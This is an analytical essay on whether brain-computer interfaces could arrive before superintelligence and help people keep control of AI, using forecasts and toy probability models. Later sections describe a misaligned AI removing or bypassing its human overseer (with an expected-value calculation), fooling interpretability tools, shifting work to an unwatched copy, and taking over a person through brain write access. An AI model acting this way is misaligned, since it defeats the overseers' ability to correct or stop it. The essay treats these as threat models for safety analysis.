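People might keep control for some time after superintelligence arrives, particularly if the takeoff is slow. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argued that a superintelligent system with no memory between tasks and no long-term aims would probably lack the information it needed to escape human control. McCaleb himself thought people might have more time if several AI systems competed with one another, if defence proved easier than attack, or if companies were slow to build systems that act on their own.

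### McCaleb's fifteen years against six

In March 2023, McCaleb estimated that people would be able to upgrade themselves in about 15 years, with "very big error bars". He expected AGI in three to four years and people to lose control two to three years after that, or about six years from when he spoke. On these estimates, people would lose control around 2029, about nine years before the upgrade arrived around 2038.

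He thought both dates could change. More researchers, money and prestige would make the upgrade arrive sooner, as would AI that helped with the science. Better interfaces to existing AI models might also make researchers more productive in the short run. Slower AI research would delay the loss of control. He didn't estimate how many years any of this would gain.

Several readers thought he was much too hopeful about the upgrade. The commenter who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety had once expected substantial enhancement in 15 to 30 years. After a few years of research, the commenter revised that to 50 to 75 years, partly because academic institutions hindered work meant to raise people above normal rather than cure a disease. Over the same period, the commenter's estimate of the time until AGI fell from 80–100 years to 1–5 years.

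This commenter wanted to delay the loss of control by about 20 years, and thought the delay might have to begin in less than six. But adding 20 years to McCaleb's six gives only 26, about half of the commenter's lowest estimate for enhancement, which was 50 years. The delay would therefore have to help mainly in some other way, and the commenter also wanted to use it for alignment research.

Another reader put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at "essentially zero". This reader thought that even if researchers already had prototypes that reliably made chimpanzees much smarter, they would need about 15 years to adapt them to people and get through ethical reviews and trials. The reader could imagine an upgrade in 30 years with radical breakthroughs and doctors far more willing to take risks. Neuralink took four and a half years to go from demonstration to first patient, which suggests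 that a human trial might start less than 15 years after such a prototype. But Neuralink knew what its implant was supposed to do, while nobody has a prototype that makes chimpanzees smarter or a good idea of how one would work.

One reader was more optimistic because sensors outside the skull can already pick up a surprising amount of brain activity, and a computer could respond by adjusting what a person sees and hears. This approach would avoid surgery and could be ready much sooner. It might be enough for collecting brain data, but it falls far short of the upgrade McCaleb had in mind.

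Almost four years later, McCaleb's estimate of six more years of human control looks reasonable. He predicted AGI in 2026 or early 2027, which is probably too early by Hassabis's definition. But his 2029 date for the loss of control falls between Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research and the date *AI 2040* gives for superintelligence without government action.

The 15 years look optimistic, since there still seems to be no published trial of enhancement in healthy people. The ultrasound estimate with massive AI help suggests that the first ten volunteers will get their implants in 2041. If that is right and control ends in 2029, the gap has grown from nine years to twelve.

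### The probability that the interface comes first

The interface could still arrive in time despite the nine-year gap between the two best guesses, because either guess could be badly wrong. A simple model can turn this uncertainty into a probability. Its medians are McCaleb's, but the spreads around them are invented, so the figures are illustrative.

Suppose each wait has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can turn out several times longer than expected. The wait for the interface has a median of 15 years and a spread of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, so there is about a two-thirds chance that it takes between 8 and 27 years. The wait until people lose control has a median of 6 years and a spread of 0.7, which gives about a two-thirds chance of 3 to 12 years. If the waits are independent, then:

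P(interface first) = Φ(ln(6 ÷ 15) ÷ √(0.6² + 0.7²)) = Φ(−0.99) ≈ 16%

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

The probability depends heavily on how uncertain the dates are. If both spreads were half as wide, it would be only 2%. Someone who is fairly confident in McCaleb's dates should therefore give the interface almost no chance of arriving in time, though the chance is higher for someone who thinks nobody can forecast such things.

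Lead times lower the probability further. If the 15 years end with the first working device, a use with a four-year lead time, such as enhanced negotiators, would have about an 8% chance of being ready before the deadline. Enhanced researchers, with a twelve-year lead time, would have about a 2% chance.

Delaying the loss of control by three years seems to help more than getting the interface three years sooner. If extra funding shortens the median wait for the interface from 15 years to 12, the probability that it comes first rises from 16% to about 23%. If people instead delay the loss of control, extending the median wait for it from 6 years to 9, the probability rises to about 29%.

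However, this difference arises because the model changes every possible wait in proportion. Going from 6 to 9 years makes each wait for the loss of control 50% longer, while going from 15 to 12 shortens each wait for the interface by only 20%. If every possible date moved by exactly three years instead, hastening the interface or delaying the loss of control would raise the probability to about 27%, because only the order of the two dates matters.

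Which version is more realistic depends on the policy. A treaty that stopped AI development for three years would postpone the deadline by a fixed amount. A lasting limit on computing power would slow research for as long as it applied, so it would gain more time the further away the deadline was. The model gives no general reason to prefer delaying superintelligence over speeding up the interface. The choice depends mainly on how much effort it takes to gain a year by each method.

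### How AI progress affects both dates

The two waits are not really independent. AI that speeds up research in general would bring forward both the interface and the loss of control, and a severe economic crisis might delay both. If the logarithms of the waits have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the interface comes first falls from 16% to about 8%:

Φ(ln(6 ÷ 15) ÷ √(0.6² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7)) = Φ(−1.40) ≈ 8%

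The median estimate for the interface is later than the one for superintelligence, so the interface mostly comes first if neurotechnology goes unusually well and AI progresses unusually slowly. This combination is less likely than if the two were independent, because a world with very fast neuroscience probably also has very capable AI.

Two of McCaleb's readers had a similar worry. One wrote that if AI systems had found a way to add even ten IQ points to alignment researchers, "then we're already dead". The other, who could imagine an upgrade in 30 years, expected almost all such rapid progress to happen in worlds where superintelligence already existed and had not killed everyone. The interface would then come too late to reduce the risk from the first superintelligence.

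The interface could also arrive in time if AI became very good at science before it became dangerous. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using AI that is smarter than GPT-4 and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins) but less capable than AGI. If the takeoff were slow and smooth enough, such systems could speed up work on implants and other ways to create superintelligent minds modelled on the human brain. A commenter replied that the general consensus was that good interfaces for extending the brain were unlikely before AGI, but said they had no citations ready.

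In the model, the interface's chance of coming first depends on the ratio between the wait for the interface and the wait until people lose control. If AI halved both, to 7.5 and 3 years respectively, the chance would still be 16%. If AI halved only the wait for the interface, the chance would be about 40%. So AI would improve the interface's chances only if it shortened the wait for the interface by a larger factor than the wait until people lose control.

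The interface could conceivably catch up if AI sped up work on it much more than work on AI itself. AI might be very good at designing the proteins that the ultrasound approach needs, and the LessWrong writer expects massive AI help to cut that approach's development time from 30 years to ten.

AI research probably benefits more from AI, though. Much of it consists of writing software and running experiments on computers, which AI systems can increasingly do without waiting for people. An implant has to work in a living brain for years. Inc. Russia, reporting on recent advances in mathematics and physics, notes that AI can't shorten the real experiments that fields such as biology require. Neuralink's latest trial, for example, follows each patient for two years, and better AI wouldn't change that. Kokotajlo also complains that AI companies are choosing to automate their own jobs first, which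 brings superintelligence closer before the rest of science gets as much help.

The period when AI is useful but not yet too powerful may also be short. If the Automated Coder arrived in mid-2028 and superintelligence in 2030, neuroscientists would have less than two years in between. They could do a lot of design work, but they couldn't follow even one volunteer for as long as Neuralink's trial does.

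The interface dates also depend on how much AI helps, so combining them with AGI forecasts without accounting for this would be misleading. The table applies the model to more recent estimates, with all waits counted from 2026, the same spreads, and any further correlation left out. The interface dates are the ultrasound estimates for ten volunteers. The deadlines are the date for superintelligence without government action in *AI 2040*, the later date its plan aims for, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI.

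| Deadline | Interface expected in 2041, with massive AI help | Interface expected in 2061, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 1% |
| 2040 | 47% | 16% |
| 2050 | 69% | 34% |

If AI advances fast enough for a 2030 deadline, it may help neuroscientists a lot, but the interface still has only an 8% chance of coming first. If AI advances slowly, the deadline may be as late as 2050, but AI may not help them as much, and the chance is 34%. The 69% chance requires AI to be extremely useful to neuroscientists for many years without becoming AGI. The institute's definition of AGI leaves some room for that, since an AI that is brilliant at designing proteins might still be worse than experts at many other tasks.

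### Hastening the interface, delaying AI, or both

Governments could try to create those favourable conditions. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to verify each other's compliance. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as good as top human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. On the table's figures, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2040 would raise the interface's chance of coming first from 8% to 47% if neuroscientists still got massive help from AI, but only to 16% if the agreement deprived them of that help. An agreement that restricted the most general systems but allowed scientific ones would therefore give the interface a much better chance than a ban on both.

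By the plan's own estimate, it or something like it has only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The possibility of such an agreement would therefore add about two to eight percentage points to the interface's overall chances, even if neuroscientists could keep using AI. 2040 is also not late enough for every use of the interface, given the twelve-year lead time for enhanced researchers.

Kokotajlo wants the time mainly for alignment research. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment even in a decade. But he thought a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might plausibly do it in a few years. If so, the delay could succeed without any interface. The plan also allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved, which would give interfaces more time in the case where people might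 need them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky argues that people can take the time to build it properly instead of either gambling on it now or never having it. He expects that rushing would kill everyone. In the meantime, biomedical research would continue with the help of narrow AI, and people who are dying could have their brains preserved in the hope that doctors could one day revive them.

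One of McCaleb's readers mentioned that Yudkowsky has also suggested increasing human intelligence, especially alongside a slowdown. A halt would give slow methods of enhancement time to work, and more capable researchers would have a better chance of solving alignment before anyone resumed building superintelligence. This is the strongest version of the argument for enhancement because it doesn't require the interface to be developed faster than superintelligence, which is currently on track to arrive first.

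But a long halt would weaken the case for interfaces in particular. Shulman thought genetic engineering was relevant only if AGI arrives late. A halt of several decades would give genetic engineering time to work, so interfaces would lose the advantage of being ready sooner.

It might also be hard to decide which AI research to allow. Yudkowsky wants people to stay well away from anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer, while using narrow AI to speed up medicine. An AI system that could design a powerful brain interface would have to be good at a great deal of science. The neuroscience it produced might also reveal how to build AGI, as Shulman and tsvibt fear. The halt would need rules strict enough to prevent this without banning the tools that make fast enhancement possible.

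Any attempt to delay superintelligence could also backfire. In the comments on McCaleb's post, the person who wanted 20 more years suggested better ways to confine AI systems, norms against sharing their code, and specialized AI that could detect unauthorized AGI projects. Another reader wanted to persuade the general public of the danger. A third warned that doing so might convince the world that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would control everything, which would speed up the race. That risk has probably shrunk since 2023, because governments and investors already know that AI is important.

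One of McCaleb's readers proposed speeding up the interface with advance market commitments, in which a government or foundation promises to buy a product if someone develops it. This could work for a device that companies already know how to specify, such as a better speech implant. For an enhancement device, the buyer would first have to decide what improvement to pay for and how to measure it. A commitment to buy devices with a certain number of channels might produce devices that meet the target but don't make anyone smarter.

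AE Studio used its own money to move from brain-computer interfaces to alignment research. By its own account, it had been successful with interfaces, building widely used open-source research tools and winning an international competition in modelling brain activity. After OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in quick succession, the company concluded that interfaces were unlikely to develop fast enough to help solve alignment. It also noticed how few people were working on alignment directly.

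The company's reason for the change was not that alignment looked easy. It reports that fewer than one in ten of the leading alignment researchers it surveyed thought today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. It has kept some of its interface work, which AE Studio's *Unlocking the Mind* calls a "passion project".

AE Studio employs programmers and data scientists, who can move to alignment research fairly easily. A neurosurgeon or an ultrasound engineer would find the move much harder, and might contribute more by slightly raising the chance that the interface arrives in time. Money is easier to move than people, so a donor who expects AGI around 2030 has good reason to favour alignment or delay. A donor who expects it around 2050 has a much better case for funding interface research now, especially the slow experiments that AI can't speed up later.

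## Whether an interface that arrives after superintelligence can still help

If superintelligence arrives around 2030, the figures above give the interface at most an 8% chance of coming first. Anyone who expects that date and still hopes the interface will offer some protection has to rely on it helping even if it arrives "soon after" superintelligence. How much a late interface could help depends on who controls the superintelligence by then, and how firmly.

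### When the outcome is already settled

An aligned superintelligence could design a better interface than people could, and do it faster, so rushing to build one beforehand would gain little. Most of the danger would also have passed by then. A reader of niplav's post quotes Shulman as calling the creation of aligned AGI through interfaces "superfluous". People would first need an aligned AGI to link with, and that AGI could supply the interface later if they wanted one. Shulman also expects advanced AGI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, which would further reduce the need for an interface.

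Some danger would remain if the AI obeyed people who meant harm. An interface could then help only if those people let others have it, and an owner of the AI who wanted a monopoly on intelligence would refuse. Treaty verification would still have some value only if no government was so far ahead that it did not need a treaty.

A friendly AI might also stop being friendly. *We have to Upgrade* lists an AGI that is "aligned long enough to help us" among the things that could make the upgrade happen sooner. But even if such an AGI designed a safe device in a day, volunteers would have to recover from surgery and learn to use it, which took two years in the earlier example of enhanced researchers. An AGI could perhaps shorten that, though brains need time to heal and adapt. People who expected the AGI to turn against them could also ask it to help prevent that directly while it was still willing.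 The interface would then be a fallback in case the AGI's help failed.

If the superintelligence is hostile and firmly in control, people can't use an interface to resist it. Developing one would take factories, operating theatres and years of trials, and the AI could stop any of these. It might offer them an interface of its own design, but they would have good reason to refuse.

### When people still have some control

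If takeoff is slow, an AI system could be far better than anyone at mathematics and programming while people could still inspect it, retrain it or switch it off. Its overseers would have to notice when something was wrong, and an interface that extended working memory might let them follow a plan with too many steps for an unaided person. The interface would help only with mistakes that people could catch with it but not without it, and before long most of the AI's plans might be too complicated even for people who had one.

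Several superintelligent systems might compete, and people could then ask one to check another's work. If two systems disagreed about whether a third was safe, somebody would have to decide which to believe. Judging an argument is often easier than coming up with it, and a brain-computer interface might make judging easier still.

People might also decide a contest between rival AI systems. Suppose strengths simply add up, and two opposing groups of systems have strengths of 100 and 85. People with a strength of 10 couldn't help the weaker group match the stronger one, but an interface that doubled their strength to 20 would let them decide the outcome. If the groups had strengths of 100 and 50, doubling would achieve nothing, and people would have no influence if the systems cooperated against them.

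Even an AI that nobody can switch off may need people to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* records a disagreement about how long AI would depend on them. One participant thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never exists.

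How much an interface could add to people's leverage depends on what the AI needs them for. The same discussion raises the possibility that workers would need no expertise because the AI could tell them what to do. In that case, an interface that improved their thinking would give them no extra leverage. It would be more useful if the AI still needed skilled human judgement.

People could also lose their influence gradually, without any system seizing it. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then its products and finally its strategy, because each step made more money. *Cyborg Periods*, a LessWrong post about how AI might overtake people in one field after another, describes a similar change in culture. AI would create more and more of the ideas that spread, until most cultural change took place on computers rather than in brains.

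An interface could slow this process by keeping people useful in more jobs and making them better at questioning what the AI recommends, but only if a great many people had one. A few enhanced executives couldn't stop rival companies from leaving everything to AI, and they would eventually lose business to those companies if AI did better without human executives.

### How long augmented people could keep pace

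In 2023, Shulman estimated a few weeks or months at most, because AI research would rapidly improve the machine part of any human-machine combination while the brain stayed much the same. The combinations would therefore become "basically AI systems".

Two decades earlier, Kurzweil (2001) gave a much longer estimate in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. Hawking had suggested that people use genetic engineering and direct brain-computer links to keep up with machines. Kurzweil thought the first engineered generation would grow up too late and still have neurons that were far too slow, since electronic circuits were already 100 million times as fast. He agreed about the links, but expected even those to keep pace for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century.

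Kurzweil imagined a very different device from anything Shulman was considering. Tiny robots spread throughout the brain would communicate wirelessly with neurons and add many trillions of connections. Even one trillion is more than 3,000 times the few hundred million called for in the LessWrong series on enhancement. Kurzweil's estimate is therefore no reason to think the first powerful implants would keep people competitive for decades.

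Kurzweil's augmented people would also keep pace mainly because the artificial part of their minds kept growing. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's point that such a brain would ultimately be "99.999…% nonbiological", which would make the biological part "pretty trivial". If the artificial part started out equal to the biological part and doubled every year, the biological part would be about a millionth of the whole after 20 years. Kurzweil didn't mind, because he regarded AI as derived from human intelligence and therefore as the next step for the same civilization.

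Hugo de Garis (2001), who led a group that built artificial brains, took the idea much further in *The Artilect War*. He claimed that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, he wrote, the child would use only about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts. He used the example to convey how horrified opponents of such machines would be. He thought it naive to expect cyborgs to prevent conflict over superintelligent machines, because all of humanity would have to become cyborgs at the same rate.

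De Garis gives the arithmetic behind his huge numbers in a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*. He assumes the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections that carry at most 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. He calculates that a hand-held machine that stored a bit on every atom could process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, but this is a guess about what physics allows. He expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and commercial chips still don't come close. If the machine's capacity doubled every year, the biological share of the combined total would take about 40 years to fall to a trillionth.

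Shulman, Kurzweil and de Garis all expect the brain to become a negligible part of the combination, but a small share of the capacity could still have a large share of the influence. McCaleb suggested that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small structure that helps produce fear and other emotions, and it influences the much larger cortex. But the two evolved together, whereas engineers would have to build an artificial part that took its direction from the brain. Doing that reliably would still require solving the control problem.

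According to a passage quoted in the comments on niplav's post, the artificial part could copy the brain's architecture and join with it gradually, so that the person kept roughly human values while becoming more capable. The same passage warns that connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could change how the original brain works. A copy of the brain's architecture might also be less efficient than an AI designed without that restriction, so the person might keep their values and still fall behind.

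### A fixed gain against a growing AI

niplav's main objection to relying on interfaces is that they give people only a constant advantage. If an interface makes overseers twice as fast or as smart, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI system becomes twice as capable. When AI capability doubles at a steady rate, the advantage lasts for:

time = doubling time × log₂(human gain)

The doubling times in the table are assumptions, close to the five months that Kokotajlo used for part of his forecast of automated coding.

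| Human gain | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 months | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 13 months | 23 months |
| Hundredfold | 27 months | 47 months |

Improving the interface tenfold adds only 13 or 23 months, however good it already is. One of niplav's readers suggests linking human brains so that people become superintelligent collectively. Even if 1,000 linked people were 1,000 times as capable as one person, which is surely an overestimate, their advantage would last only 40 months at the faster rate.

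Shulman's few weeks or months correspond to modest gains in ability. The stimulation experiments described earlier improved patients' recall by 15% in one case and about 37% in another. If overall ability rose by as much and AI capability doubled every four months, AI progress would offset those gains in about three and a half weeks and just under two months, respectively. However, a 15% improvement in recalling words from a list does not imply a 15% improvement in overseeing AI.

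The calculation assumes that the interface arrives just as AI draws level with unaided people. Each month of delay after that takes a month off the time in the table. A tenfold gain that arrives a year late leaves people ahead for only about one month at the faster rate, and one that arrives two years late never puts them ahead. For a hundredfold gain, "or soon after" therefore means within 27 or 47 months of AI drawing level, depending on the rate.

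The estimate for ultrasound with massive AI help was 2041. If AI matched people in 2030 and its capability then doubled every four months, the first volunteers would have to become more than eight billion times as capable to catch up. If it doubled every seven months, they would have to become nearly half a million times as capable. Exponential growth may well not last that long, but it would have to stop quite early for a late interface to let people catch up.

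Growth could also speed up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, a hundredfold gain would last about 14 months instead of 27. No gain would last longer than 16 months, because the doubling times would add up to no more than that. Real systems would run into physical limits, but this mathematical illustration shows why a fast takeoff makes even a very good interface nearly useless for keeping pace.

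If governments paused AI development at the level of top human experts, a twofold gain from an interface would keep its full value for as long as the pause lasted. A late interface is therefore much more useful with a pause than as a substitute for one.

Another assumption is that a single scale can measure both people and AI. An overseer doesn't need to be as capable as the AI system if checking its work is easier than doing it. If checking takes a tenth of the ability needed to do the work, overseers start with a tenfold margin, which gives them another 13 months at the faster rate, with or without an interface. But some work is no easier to check than to do, and a deceptive AI system can make checking harder.

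### Better interfaces and AI assistance

The table also assumes no further human gains after the interface arrives, although interfaces would presumably improve too. If better interfaces doubled human ability every two years while the AI's ability doubled every four months, a tenfold initial advantage would last 16 months instead of 13. To keep their lead indefinitely, people would have to improve as fast as the AI.

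That would be difficult for implants, since each new version might require more surgery and training. *Not prosthetics*, in the LessWrong series, points out that the medical market doesn't push companies towards enhancement either.

People would also use AI, so a better AI would make them more capable. A person working with the latest system only has to contribute something it lacks, not match it unaided. If that contribution stayed valuable as AI improved, the pair could remain ahead of the same AI working alone.

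niplav expects this to become difficult once AI is better than people at most of a task, because the person then holds the system back. In an invented example, a project takes ten hours, nine of them for the AI and one for a person. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, its share shrinks to about five minutes, and the whole project takes 65 minutes. An interface that makes the person twice as fast cuts this to 35 minutes. But if the AI can also do the person's share, it finishes everything in six minutes.

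The interface nearly doubles the pair's speed in this example, but the owner could save far more time by leaving the person out. niplav adds that AI systems may come to use concepts so unfamiliar that translating them for people takes more and more time. A faster connection would do little to shorten that work, since the person would still have to learn the concepts.

### When a person still improves the result

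*Cyborg Periods* divides the progress of AI in any field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing to the AI's work or make it worse. When the post was published in 2023, it placed alignment research and high-level decisions in organizations in the human period, chess in the AI period, and visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period.

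One of the post's contributors suggested in the comments that the best way to spend $1,000 on a project could show which period a field is in. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, every dollar moved from AI to people makes the result worse.

Adding a person who can always accept the AI's answer can still make decisions worse if the person doesn't know when to accept it. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, there is one on which the person's judgement is better than the AI's. If the person overrules the AI ten times, including that one, nine decisions get worse and one gets better. To improve on this, an interface would have to help the person recognize the rare case in which they are right, not just intervene faster.

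Even the chess example is disputed. One commenter cited a discussion suggesting that people working with chess programs still beat the programs alone. The contributor replied that the evidence was old, and that ratings for teams and programs are hard to compare because tournaments between programs give them all the same hardware. The contributor thought money would now improve play more if spent on computing power than on adding a top player. Top-level games also end in draws so often that any remaining human contribution would be hard to detect.

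The evidence on programming in 2026 is easier to misread because the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone compares people alone with AI alone. A company could pass the milestone even if engineers working with AI still did better than AI alone.

The estimates of coding uplift from METR and Anthropic's employees also don't show whether people still improve on what AI does alone, because they compare engineers who have AI with engineers who don't. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to AI alone and to AI with engineers, at equal total cost. They could then repeat the test with each new generation of AI to see whether the human contribution was shrinking.

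### Decisions that outlast the advantage

People may not need to keep pace with AI for long if they use a brief advantage well. *Cyborg Periods* argues that even short cyborg periods could be pivotal, because people working with AI would be more powerful than before and would better understand what very advanced AI will be like. According to the post, they would probably make many of the key decisions about deploying such AI during that time. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* likewise argues that early changes can affect who has power and which tools are available during later ones.

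For example, an interface might help a company's leaders understand a new AI system for only four months. If they used that time to prevent the system from designing its successors without human checks, the decision could protect people long after the interface stopped helping.

But nobody could have surgery, recover and learn to use an implant within those four months, so good early decisions do little to support the case for an interface that arrives after AGI.

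The exception is that different fields may reach the AI period at different times. AI could be superhuman at AI research while people still contributed to diplomacy or to running large organizations. An interface that arrived a year or two too late for alignment researchers might then still help negotiators agree on limits, if governments could still enforce them. How long the interface remained useful would depend heavily on when AI became superhuman at persuasion, because it could then influence the negotiators too.

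## Why an interface alone does not solve the control problem

Suppose that before anyone builds superintelligence, surgeons can safely implant a brain-computer interface that reads and writes as fast as anyone could want. The timing argument is still incomplete without an explanation of how having the interface would let people control the AI.

Musk told Altman (2016), in the interview *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that people with a fast enough connection to their phones and computers would each become an "AI human symbiote". He thought this would also solve the control problem if everyone who wanted such a connection could have one, because "we are the AI, collectively".

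### The argument behind the slogan

A control problem requires two parties, one that gives instructions and another that may act against them. People have no control problem with their own memory, and if an AI system became part of a person in the same way, there would be no separate AI to control. Musk again used the limbic system and the cortex as his model, remarking that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either.

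He also qualified the slogan, telling Altman that he was making a prediction, not a recommendation, and that a merge was the best outcome he could think of, though someone else might think of a better one. He worried more about a company or a small group controlling AI, or a dictator's spies stealing it, than about AI turning on people by itself, which he didn't expect to happen right away.

Distributing AI widely is a sensible answer to the worry that a dictator could monopolize it, since a dictator with a powerful AI is less frightening if everybody else has one too. Sharing the AI would break the monopoly even if people used keyboards, though less efficiently than with brain-computer interfaces. But a company that owned the AI would keep its monopoly even if everybody had an excellent interface to it.

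For an AI that does act on its own, the claim rests on a comparison with the brain that niplav thinks fails. The limbic system is not an optimizer that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. The two also share a body, so neither could thrive for long if the other died, whereas an AI system in a data centre can keep running after its user's death. Even in the brain, the two sometimes fail to work together, as when someone struggles to stop smoking.

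### A faster link to the same goal

Training determines what an AI system pursues, and connecting the system to a brain doesn't change that by itself. For example, a social media feed might rank posts by how long they keep people scrolling. With data from users' brains, it could predict sooner and more accurately which posts hold their attention. It would then get better at keeping them scrolling, even though nobody wanted that. If its makers instead trained it to increase a brain signal for satisfaction, it would favor whatever produces the signal, including posts that satisfy people for a moment without doing them any good.

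An Effective Altruism Forum user asked in *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* whether connecting AI models to human brains could help the models understand human values. One commenter objected that the main difficulty is getting a system to aim at anything its makers choose, rather than getting it to understand. A system could understand human values well and still not pursue them.

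niplav argues that someone at a keyboard can probably do everything to an AI system that someone with an implant can, such as give it feedback, study its network or analyse its choices. The implant only makes them quicker, and a constant gain in speed doesn't last against a growing AI. If none of the things people can do to an AI system makes it aligned, doing them faster won't make it much safer.

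Speed could still matter for oversight. Some researchers hope to build AI systems that act only as an overseer would approve. An overseer with an interface might be able to follow such a system's reasoning as it happens, instead of reading about the final plan in a report afterwards. They might then notice halfway through that the system is hiding information, and stop it.

For a brain-computer interface to help people control an AI, somebody has to translate the activity of an artificial network into something a brain can understand. This is the central task of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI systems, and adding electrodes doesn't help with it. A capable system might also exploit the translation. In an example from niplav, a system that knows enough about psychology and the inspection tools changes its own network so that the tools mislead the person using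 them, for instance by showing signs that it is suffering from its confinement. The same trick would work on an ordinary screen, but people can look away from a screen, ask a colleague and come back the next day. That is harder if the misleading information arrives as one of their own thoughts.

### Whether the AI has to be aligned first

Shulman argues that people would first need an aligned AGI to link with, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for a merge. If the AGI already pursues what people want, they can talk to it, and the link is a convenience. Linking with a misaligned AGI would connect it more closely to a person whose wishes it doesn't share.

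A defender of merging with AI could argue that a system connected to someone from the start of its training might learn that person's aims, so nobody would have to link with an unfamiliar system that was already trained. That is possible, but the training would then be what aligned the system, not the interface. Somebody would still have to solve the alignment problem, though with better data, by showing that the training gives the system the person's aims and not just an ability to predict and please them.

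Another answer is that the AI need not be a complete agent. niplav suggests leaving people not only long-term plans but also all predictions about people and societies, in case humanity decides that AI systems shouldn't contain models of human beings. The AI would then be a very capable component that lacked what it needed to manipulate anyone. People could link with it without first having an aligned AGI, as long as it remained a component. But a system good enough at science and programming to be worth merging with might learn to make long-term plans and predict people by itself.

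### Why a misaligned system would cut the person out

Whatever its goal, a misaligned system would have a reason to remove a person who can overrule it, as niplav expects. Whether it would try depends on its chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores 100 when its plan goes ahead and 0 when it doesn't, and that its human part stops 30% of its plans. Leaving the person in place gives it 70 on average. If it tries to get round the person, it succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise its makers shut it down. Trying therefore pays when:

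100 × *p* > 70, or *p* > 0.7

A weak system would do better to leave the person alone, but a more capable one would do better to interfere, because it would be more likely to succeed. If the person stopped 90% of the system's plans, interfering would be worthwhile at any probability of success above 0.1. The human veto is therefore most secure when the person rarely disagrees with the system, which is also when it is least needed.

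An AI could bypass the person connected to it without violence. It could present its decisions in a form that the person always accepts, or move the important work to a copy with nobody attached. Engineers might respond by making the AI unable to run without a living brain, but that wouldn't give the person control over what it does.

niplav's argument assumes that the system pursues its goal as far as it can. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, keeps that assumption and changes the goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim at whatever people prefer but start out unsure what that is. Suppose such a machine has a plan that its user would welcome with a probability of 60%, for a gain of 10, and would otherwise regret, for a loss of 20:

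acting without asking = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

letting the user decide = 0.6 × 10 = 6

This machine does better with a person involved, provided that person judges correctly. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to keep the person involved, and a keyboard is enough for it to ask them questions.

An interface might even weaken the arrangement. If brain data led the machine to assign a 99% probability to its user welcoming the plan, acting without asking would have an expected value of 9.7 and asking would have one of 9.9, so even a slight delay could outweigh the 0.2 gained by asking. This does no harm if the decoder is accurate, but a systematic decoding error would leave the machine confident in a wrong estimate, with little incentive to accept correction.

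Russell also objects to merging more bluntly, saying that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. Someone who thinks nobody can stop dangerous AI could agree with him and still want the surgery. For people who think it might be stopped, his remark is a reason to examine the kind of machine they are building before they adapt their brains to it.

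### Letting the system write to the brain

Developers who don't trust an AI system would like to keep it inside computers, without access to robots or factories. Merging it with a person would instead connect it to somebody with hands, colleagues and a bank account. niplav thinks a misaligned system with direct write access to a person's nervous system would have a better chance of taking control of them and using them to spread. People have always had to deal with others who tried to manipulate them by talking, but nothing in their past prepared the brain for hostile interference with its neurons.

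Even a device with no intelligence can take over someone's behaviour to some extent. The LessWrong series on enhancing a small group describes a patient who found that an electrode in her thalamus produced erotic sensations, and pressed the button so persistently that she neglected her obligations.

Engineers could limit the device to a few bits and a few brain regions, but that would make it less useful, and niplav points out that the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments. A read-only device avoids the danger, although the AI system would still learn about human psychology more quickly. Collecting brain data and verifying treaties require only reading, so this objection hardly applies to them. It is most serious for a full merge, which requires writing to much of the brain.

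Write access also undermines the human veto, because the AI could alter the same brain that is supposed to decide whether to stop it.

### AI with nobody in it

Musk's condition was that anyone who wants to merge with AI can do so. Even if everyone did, a single superintelligence without a person in it would still pose a control problem. For "we are the AI" to be true, every powerful AI would also have to have a person in it. Today's AI systems run without one, and companies would have little reason to add a person who slowed the AI down.

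Musk could reply that merged people would keep such a system in check, as they would an aspiring dictator. That might work if they were nearly as capable as the system and if defence were not much harder than attack. But in a later interview, he said that if current trends continue, human intelligence will eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence. He wanted to make sure humans were at least "along for the ride", a much more modest hope than being the AI.

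The word "collectively" raises a further difficulty, because many people who each have their own AI are not a single agent. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, discuss how people could become one by connecting their brains until each person can draw on what the others know, and perhaps until they share one stream of thought. An economist connected to a physicist could notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. People with a common goal could also be sure that none of them would secretly work against it.

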